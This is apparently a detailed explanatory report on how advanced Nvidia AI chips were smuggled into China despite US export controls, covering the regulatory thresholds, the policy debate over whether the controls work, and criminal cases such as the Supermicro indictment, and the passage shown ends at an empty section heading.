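# Smuggling of advanced AI chips to China under US export controls

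## What the export controls forbid and what counts as smuggling

Since October 2022 US regulations have required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time officials have presumed they would refuse one. Restricted chips have reached China anyway. Prosecutors and journalists have described how brokers, shell companies (firms with little real business that hide the buyer), server makers' employees and data-centre firms in Southeast Asia moved them there. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of the rest is allegation, so it matters whether a claim was proved in court, admitted by a defendant, alleged in criminal charges, reported by a newspaper or estimated by an analyst.

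In this report, smuggling means physically moving restricted chips into China in violation of US export law, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The US government has changed which chips it restricts several times, and Chinese companies can also use restricted chips that never enter China.

### From the chip maker to the end user

An AI chip, or GPU (short for "graphics processing unit", after its original use), is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of these chips together, and they call the resulting computing power "compute". Most of the chips in the smuggling cases are data-centre models from the American company Nvidia: the A100, the H100 and H200, and the newer B200 and B300.

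Advanced chips are convenient to control because so few countries can make them. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a Georgetown University paper that predates the AI chip rules, describes the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced semiconductors, which gives them the option of withholding the chips. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, but US law still covers them. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The official reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, wrote when it published the first rule that China was using advanced computing to speed up and sharpen its military decision making (BIS,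 2022).

Data-centre GPUs are seldom shipped individually. Nvidia offers the H100 in sets of four or eight mounted on a baseboard. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus fit the board into a machine with ordinary processors, memory and cooling. A distributor may then resell the server, possibly to a cloud company that keeps it and rents out time on it. The end user, the organisation that uses the chips, can therefore be three or four sales away from Nvidia.

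The country where chips are invoiced does not reliably show where they went. Fortune (2025) reported that customers who invoice in Singapore brought Nvidia $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia said in a filing that these products were "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed to Singapore.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

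Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular buyers, above all the telecoms company Huawei. The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China and restricted chips by their performance. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) lists these limits as 4,800, on a scale explained below, and 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 and H100 reached both. Nvidia already needed a licence to sell either chip to China. It disclosed in a securities filing of 31 August 2022 that the government had imposed this requirement on 26 August, by direct notice and with immediate effect.

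Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The slower links put these chips outside the rule, and Chinese companies could buy them freely for about a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so that arithmetic speed alone could bring a chip under control. It also added a test of performance density (performance per unit of chip area), so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining a larger number of smaller chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, concluded in *All In* (2023) that the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 were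 now off limits to all Chinese entities and their subsidiaries. It read the rule as a warning to chip designers not to make high-performance chips for China, because the controls would eventually cover those chips too. Nvidia made another one anyway.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. The rule also required licences for exports to a long list of other countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion, the sending of goods to a user or country other than the declared one, though BIS presumed approval for most of those applications. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not on that list, so a firm there with no Chinese parent could still buy H100s without a licence.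 BIS did not restrict renting chips over the internet, but it asked cloud companies for comments on the issue.

Court papers sometimes confuse the 2022 and 2023 rules. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS special agent's sworn statement in a Texas smuggling case, attributes the 2023 density thresholds to the 2022 rule. That mistake would make a legal shipment of H800s in early 2023 look illegal.

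### How the 4,800 threshold works

The regulations measure arithmetic speed as "total processing performance", or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the number listed on a manufacturer's data sheet under "TOPS" or "teraflops". Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length adjusts for this. For example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give 4,800. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest one counts.

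Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model's calculations and, according to Nvidia, doubles the speed. The rule counts only "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut. The H100's dense speed is half the listed figure, about 990 teraflops, and multiplying that by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The 8-bit figures give the same result.

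Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Tom's Hardware found listings that gave it 148 teraflops at 16 bits, and 148 × 16 is 2,368. That is under half of 4,800, which makes the design look more cautious than it was. The regulations have a lower tier as well. In full, the tests for data-centre chips are:

- TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 5.92 (the upper tier);
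- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 (the lower tier).

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100, though it mislabels the unit. Both numbers imply an area of about 816 square millimetres, which fits the article's description of the H20 as a cut-down H100. The H20 fell below the lower tier's TPP threshold by 32 points and its density threshold by about 0.3. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

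Neither test covers memory. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100, and memory speed is often the limiting factor in running a finished model rather than training a new one. SemiAnalysis put one of the new China chips more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running large language models.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, adds up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its dense 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15. The study counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, which implies a TPP of about 5,000 for the A100, just above the threshold. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for the H200 and the H100, so an H200 counts as exactly 1, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80.

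| Chip | TPP (approx.) | H100e | When China sales first needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 0.32 | August 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1 | August 2022 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1 | From launch |

The unit is a fair guide to how much training a stock of chips can support, but, like the threshold, it understates how useful the H20 is for running models.

### The H20 and the H200

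In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the far broader AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and would have restricted Chinese use of cloud computing in third countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule but restricted exports of the H20 chip to China.

In an April securities filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the US government had notified it directly of a new licence requirement for selling China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP does not measure either kind of bandwidth. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

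Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, because the regulations let BIS create a licence requirement by informing a company of it. The letter takes effect without a published rule and binds only the company that receives it. Outsiders may learn of it only if that company has to tell its investors.

The Entity List is a public list of organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service criticised the list because a listing covered only the named parts and subsidiaries of a company. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS never listed Honor, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. The list matters less for an H100, which requires a licence for export to any buyer in China, than for goods below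 the threshold.

The US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, and in August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. China then restricted imports of the chip. It raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and in September its market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. From then on, Chinese policy was a bigger obstacle to lawful H20 purchases than US policy.

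In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed, in return for a 25% payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and weaker chips such as the H100 fall below both limits, but the B200 and B300 do not.

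The easier policy comes with strict conditions. A company may not ship more of a product to China than half of what it has shipped to American users, and its shipments to China may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other places. The policy also covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial. So do sales to a Chinese company's data centre abroad, which means a firm that could have an application for H200s in Shanghai considered would probably be refused H200s in Malaysia.

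When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the change, it argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The government collects the payment as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. In *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether this complies with a ban on charging fees in connection with export licences. It was also unclear whether China wanted the chips. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was saying China had rejected them.

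### When an unlicensed export is a crime

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for all these rules. According to O'Neill, it covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, whether by Americans or foreigners. A Malaysian trader who forwards a server to Shenzhen can break US law without dealing with an American.

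Shipping without a required licence is a violation even if done by mistake, and BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is more. Congress set the $300,000 figure, which rises with inflation. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. A crime requires wilfulness, which in practice means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, and attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties. The Act separately forbids buying, storing, financing or forwarding goods while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to, and making false statements to export officials.

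So whether someone in the chain has broken the law depends largely on what they knew. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and prosecutors can infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to look. BIS publishes "red flags" that oblige a seller to ask questions. Even so, the knowledge standard limits a company's responsibility for what its customers do later. A distributor who sells to a plausible buyer in Malaysia, with nothing odd in the paperwork, has probably committed no crime even if the servers turn up in Shenzhen a month later. That gives a smuggler good reason to put several companies between the manufacturer and the real buyer.

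Prosecutors can also use other statutes. One makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly send goods out of the United States contrary to any law. Another punishes false statements in the export declarations that exporters must file for any shipment worth $2,500 or more and for anything that needs a licence. The complaint that O'Neill swore in December 2025 charges Fanyue Gong with smuggling and conspiracy but brings no count under the 2018 Act, so a tally of prosecutions under that Act alone would omit the case. The controls also cover products that contain the chips. O'Neill lists baseboards carrying A100s, and Supermicro servers built around them, as goods that need a licence for China just as the chips do.

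### Smuggling, licensed sales, stockpiles and rented chips

Public debate often lumps together four ways a Chinese developer can get American compute, of which only smuggling is illegal by definition. Chinese law does not forbid reselling smuggled chips inside China, where an open grey market has grown up. Diversion is a wider term than smuggling because it covers any chips that leave their declared route, including those that may stop in a third country or be seized on the way. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buys H100s without a licence and runs them there, it breaks US law, but the chips do not enter China, and Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling leave them out.

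Licensed sales, such as the H20 sales that BIS approved in August 2025, are lawful and appear in company accounts. The same is true of sales of chips that needed no licence when Nvidia sold them, including every H20 that reached China before April 2025.

Purchases made before a rule took effect remain lawful, and some of the best-known Chinese models were trained on chips bought this way. According to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on A100s it had stockpiled before October 2022, and its R1 model on H800s, which the rules did not restrict until October 2023. When companies asked for more notice of its rules, BIS told them that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Beijing had also prepared, since the terms it set Nvidia in 2020 entitle Chinese customers to buy a year's supply of GPUs. An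 A100 or H800 in a Chinese data centre is therefore not evidence of a crime. A B200 is much harder to explain, because Nvidia released it after the rules began and BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to export one.

The last route is remote access, in which a Chinese customer uses chips in another country over a network. The law treats the shipment of the server to, say, Malaysia as the export, and that shipment may need no licence if the buyer there is not Chinese-owned. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the export controls then in force generally permitted such rentals, subject to restrictions on use and checks of the customer against sanctions lists.

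## The main views of what the controls achieved

Analysts disagree about what the controls achieved. Some, including researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, hold that the controls cut China's computing power substantially and that better enforcement could stop the smuggling. Others argue that the controls mainly drove Chinese buying underground, because high prices for banned chips attract suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls backfired by depriving American companies of a market and speeding up Chinese chipmaking.

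### Compared with what?

Comparing the number of chips smuggled into China with the number Chinese companies would have bought if the law had allowed it is a fairer test of the controls than asking whether they kept out every chip, a standard by which any smuggling looks like a failure.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but there are hints. Chinese technology companies ordered $5 billion worth of the American AI chips they could still buy legally in 2023, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Gregory Allen of CSIS, who used to work on AI strategy at the Pentagon, told a Senate subcommittee that without the controls it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who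 said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on chip shipments.

Rough estimates of what the controls achieved depend heavily on the comparison chosen. *America's chip export controls are working* (Asia Times, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, by the economist Tom Hwang (2026), cites the institute's finding that unrestricted sales of the H200 could cut that lead to as little as 1.2 times. Hwang also projects that smugglers would take about 4% of American chip output in 2026 if they diverted the same share as in 2024.

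If the American total of new compute is set at 100, China would have 2 to 5 from its own chips, 6 to 9 with smuggled chips included, and as much as 83 if it could buy H200s freely. Smuggling would therefore double or triple China's supply of new compute but still leave it with about a tenth of what it might have bought. These figures are projections based on other projections, and the 83 is an extreme case. People could reach opposite verdicts on the controls depending on whether they look only at the growth from smuggling or only at the gap to free trade.

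### Controls that work but leak

Chris McGuire spent almost three years on President Biden's National Security Council and helped design the controls. Now at the Council on Foreign Relations, he defended them in 2026 on a podcast hosted by his colleague Sebastian Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*.

McGuire's argument starts from a bet that he and other officials made in 2021 and 2022. They thought AI models would keep improving as developers used more compute, and they knew that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies made most of the equipment needed to manufacture advanced chips. They reasoned that denying China the chips would hold back its AI, and that the effect would grow as each generation of models needed more of them. McGuire said that without the controls, Chinese companies "would scale massively", with large state subsidies. Mallaby, who has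 turned against the policy, found that plausible because China had already expanded its energy supply and could presumably have done the same with its chip clusters.

McGuire expects the damage to build up over time, so DeepSeek's strong model of early 2025 did not surprise him. In his view, a developer could still get a pretty good model out of relatively few chips. This reasoning could excuse any number of good Chinese models as having come too early. But McGuire also made a claim that is easier to test. He thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China would not have enough compute inside its borders to train a leading model in a reasonable time, assuming the United States did not sell it much.

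McGuire also acknowledged that Chinese companies smuggled chips and, at the time of the podcast, could legally train models on American cloud services. He agreed when Mallaby suggested that the cloud loophole was bigger than the part of the policy being enforced. He saw these gaps as a reason to tighten the rules. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published in December, McGuire (2026) welcomed a November rule that restricts large-scale cloud rentals.

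CNAS has argued for better enforcement since 2023, so it has a reputational interest in the question, though not a commercial one. In a paper that year, it put the tolerable level of smuggling at tens or hundreds of chips a year, because developing a leading model then took thousands or tens of thousands. It added that even if smuggling exceeded that level, enforcement would be worthwhile because it would make keeping up more expensive for China.

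CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which draws on a model by Timothy Fist and Erich Grunewald, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with enormous uncertainty. By the standard of 2023, the controls seem to have failed by a very wide margin, even allowing for the growth of AI clusters since. The paper says that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the controls, but it estimates that smuggled chips provided only about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. The rest came from Huawei's chips and legally sold H20s, and McGuire regards the failure to restrict the H20 as an oversight.

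CNAS blames weak enforcement on a lack of money and information. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce every export control it administers. CNAS recommends a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, notification of resales, and software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.

James Sanders, a CNAS researcher, said in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that the United States could reduce smuggling to "negligible levels" if it had the political will, and that the controls were "still effective" despite the smuggling at the time. In the same article, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, set the more modest aim of making evasion costly, risky and limited in scale. That aim seems more realistic. If that is the aim, evidence of smuggling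 alone cannot show that the policy failed.

### Buying that moved out of sight

Hwang comes closest to arguing that the controls mostly rerouted the trade. He works on trade policy for the Canadian government, but the essay gives his personal views and he has no obvious commercial stake. He starts from the idea that the wider the price gap a trade barrier creates, the more people can earn by getting round it. By June 2026 a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). That leaves close to half a million dollars per server to pay for brokers, shell companies and forged documents.

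A crackdown makes smuggling riskier but also makes chips scarcer, which raises the reward for those who still smuggle. Hwang compares this to Prohibition, when a ban on alcohol enriched organised crime. He concludes that the response to such barriers is always "more creative routing, not less trade", and that the profit goes to smugglers instead of Nvidia and AMD.

He also thinks officials have little ability to detect any of this. No public system records how much computing capacity crosses borders. Checks on where exported chips end up are rudimentary, and cloud companies can resell the same capacity through several layers of middlemen. When a smuggled chip replaces a lawful sale, it may not appear in any public record.

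Events in 2025 gave this argument some support. Epoch AI judged that restricting the H20 in April increased the incentive to smuggle, and noted a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July. Without a figure for the months before April, though, it is hard to tell how much smuggling the new restriction added.

Hwang overstates his case in saying that trade does not fall. Unless Chinese buyers don't care about price, they will buy fewer servers at $1 million than at half that. The B300 price does not support his claim that restricted chips sell at a premium of several hundred percent. He also projects that smugglers will take 4% of American output, which is far less than the unrestricted sales calculated above. It is more defensible to say that controls reduce the trade and make what remains much harder to track.

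Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and the author of a book on the AI company DeepMind, is a more awkward critic for McGuire because he used to agree with him and supported the controls in a long Washington Post essay. After a trip to China, he argued in the New York Times that they had failed, according to The Wire China's podcast *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). On the podcast, he called the controls hard to enforce, citing smuggling, disguised cloud accounts and a government that he said has only about three people checking for banned goods bound for China. He gave no source for that number.

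Mallaby has a further objection that does not depend on smuggling. He argued that by treating China as the main threat, Washington gave up a chance to work with Beijing on keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that this chance never existed, because Chinese officials regard arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

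The longest historical record comes from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, describes how the Soviet Union evaded CoCom's controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. In one case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold it milling machines that it used to make its submarines quieter. The study calls today's controls "similarly porous" and China "a more adept target". The Soviet economy made poor use of much of the technology it obtained, while Chinese companies absorb and build on what they get, so a leak of the same size would do more damage now.

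CoCom did have some effect, however. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The study predicts that controls on China will weaken gradually as the list of restricted goods grows and allies lose patience, which is a weaker claim than Hwang's.

### Controls that backfire

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in Taipei in May 2025 that "export control was a failure" (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had roughly halved in four years. He also said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025).

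The reasoning is that a Chinese developer who can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei. The sale helps pay for Huawei's next chip, and the developer's engineers learn to write software for Huawei's chips. Selling China older Nvidia chips would keep that business with an American company, while reserving the newest chips for American companies. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that "we support export control", so that American companies would have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). A year later he told senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

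Nvidia would gain from the policy Huang recommends. China, including Hong Kong, supplied about 9% of its $216 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 13% the year before. The company also had reason to play down smuggling. CyberScoop quotes Huang saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

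David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a related case in 2025. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted Nvidia to take market share from Huawei, though not by selling its best products (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). A month earlier, he had dismissed the risk of smuggling. He objected that people talk as if chips could leave in a briefcase, but "these are server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons". He said they "don't walk out doors" and that it is easy to verify where they are (Alper 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, Reuters).

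Sacks was right about the largest systems, but smugglers can move eight-GPU servers, which are much smaller than a full rack. CNAS found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips, some for single cards. Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Even a two-ton rack is easy to find only if an inspector visits the building. Sacks himself has said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law on chip security.

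People with less at stake than Nvidia also think the controls backfired. In *H200*, technology policy analyst James A. Lewis describes decades of American attempts to keep China two generations behind in computer chips. Faster chips kept making the limits obsolete, buyers used older chips instead, and China invested more in making its own. Daniel Castro (2026) argues similarly in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Castro leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include corporations. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* warned that strict controls might be ineffective while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It assumed that AI progress had plateaued, which developments in 2026 have not supported.

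Allen's testimony gives the most careful reply to the argument that export controls pushed China to make its own chips. China came to dominate solar cells although the United States placed no export controls on the equipment for making them. In 2019, when no significant control applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, an effort that involved more than 800 people. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* adds that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014. China would clearly have tried to replace American chips anyway. Allen accepts, though, that American restrictions since 2018 made Chinese leaders more eager to do so, and neither source establishes how much sooner China will succeed as a result.

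President Trump's approval of H200 sales to ten Chinese companies was a chance to try Huang's remedy, but Beijing objected, and by mid-May 2026 the companies had not received any chips, Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports. Huang's supporters can argue that years of restrictions taught China not to depend on American suppliers, while his critics can argue that China would have ended its dependence anyway. Either way, selling older chips cannot hold back Huawei if Beijing won't let companies buy them. Beijing's objection also means that a fair estimate of what China would have bought without the controls has to start in 2022, before they had shaped Beijing's policy.

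### Which claims can be true together

Most of these claims are more compatible than the debate suggests. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*, the committee's chairman calls the controls "highly effective" and, in the same sentence, credits them with forcing China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". If the controls had no effect, Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers. CNAS has also published concerns from the other camps, in a commentary (CNAS 2023) that called the controls "too leaky" to reliably slow dangerous AI and warned that they could damage American companies' dominance of the market.

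The controls could also have deprived China of much compute in the short run while strengthening its chip industry in the long run. Allen similarly says they both helped and hindered Chinese companies at different times. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that limits on chipmaking tools significantly slowed China's chip industry. It also finds that limits on AI chips did not stop Chinese labs from producing competitive models, though the limits may make it harder to run those models for large numbers of users.

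Other claims do conflict. Hwang's strongest sentence implies that smugglers replaced all the lost sales, but Chinese companies are short of compute. Buyers also pay double for a smuggled server, which they would not do if Huawei's chips were already a full substitute for Nvidia's. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built from smuggled parts are a "dead end" because Nvidia won't support or repair them, but people paying $1 million per server evidently expect the servers to work.

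### The facts that would settle it

Five questions of fact divide these views:

- How many restricted chips reached China, and what share is that of the number it would have bought freely? McGuire called the number of diverted chips the most important thing for Congress to find out from Huang in December 2026, and said Huang could not or would not provide it.
- How far did chips rented abroad and chips made in China replace the ones that Chinese companies could not import? The more they did, the less the controls cost China, even if smuggling was small.
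- What did Chinese developers lose? Mallaby puts their models three to six months behind and thinks such a gap matters less than how quickly companies put AI to use. McGuire thinks any lead is worth having and expects this one to grow.
- Did the United States know more about China's computing power when most purchases were legal?
- Does a crackdown reduce the number of chips that get through, or does it mostly raise their price? The near doubling of B300 prices fits McGuire's account, in which chips become scarce, and also Hwang's, in which smuggling becomes more rewarding. Only a count of the chips could tell the two apart.

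## How restricted chips were moved to China, as shown in criminal cases

Criminal cases describe how smuggled chips travelled in more detail than any other source, though they don't show how many were smuggled. The eight cases below, which prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought since early 2025, follow a fairly consistent pattern. A company that isn't the real buyer orders the chips. The chips leave under false papers, usually for a third country, and the money often comes from China. Most of this is still allegation. A Texas businessman and a Taiwanese broker have pleaded guilty, while the best-known defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty.

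### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below is the prosecutors' version and comes mostly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

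Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The servers held H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which needed a licence that neither the defendants nor Supermicro had.

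Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of that total, went to China in roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They plainly believe that much more went the same way, since they describe "massive quantities" of diverted servers, but they don't give a figure for the rest in their announcement. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

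As Company-1 bought more servers, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the billions of dollars' worth of servers it claimed to use.

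In August 2025 the compliance team inspected the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing. The team counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published in December 2026. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines and that the real servers had already gone to China. They allege that the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all.

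Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again that December, when the US Commerce Department sent an officer to check on the purchases. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them the day before, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions, according to EconoTimes, citing the indictment. He was arrested three months later.

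Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, namely to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March charges did not include the obstruction count. When Sun entered the plea, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that it was part of a deal with prosecutors and that any terms on cooperation were undisclosed. EconoTimes later reported that the deal requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want it. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

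By pleading guilty, Sun admitted a central allegation, that he took part in a conspiracy to send servers to China illegally. The plea doesn't prove the case against the other two defendants, Liaw and Chang. Liaw can dispute anything Sun says about him, and his lawyers will no doubt argue that a witness awaiting sentence has a reason to help prosecutors. Constantin (2026) noted in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang had not appeared in court by the time of the plea. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

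Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026 but was postponed after his lawyer told the judge that documents Supermicro had to hand over to the government could matter to his defence. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives the new date as March 2027. EconoTimes later reported that Liaw was due in court on 3 May.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the three men had deceived the company, which cut ties with all of them. In August 2026 Supermicro announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had already resigned, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. US authorities are still investigating. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the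 company has received a grand jury subpoena about its compliance programme and Liaw's indictment, and subpoenas and inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), BIS and foreign authorities.

Liaw had left Supermicro once before, during an internal investigation that preceded SEC accounting charges against the company. He returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, about two months after the scheme began, according to the indictment. In 2024 the auditor EY resigned, and the board investigation that followed looked at export controls among other things. According to Gerut, it found lapses in process and led the company to promise a new finance chief. Prosecutors say Company-1 started buying in 2024, the same year EY resigned.

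### Buyers on paper

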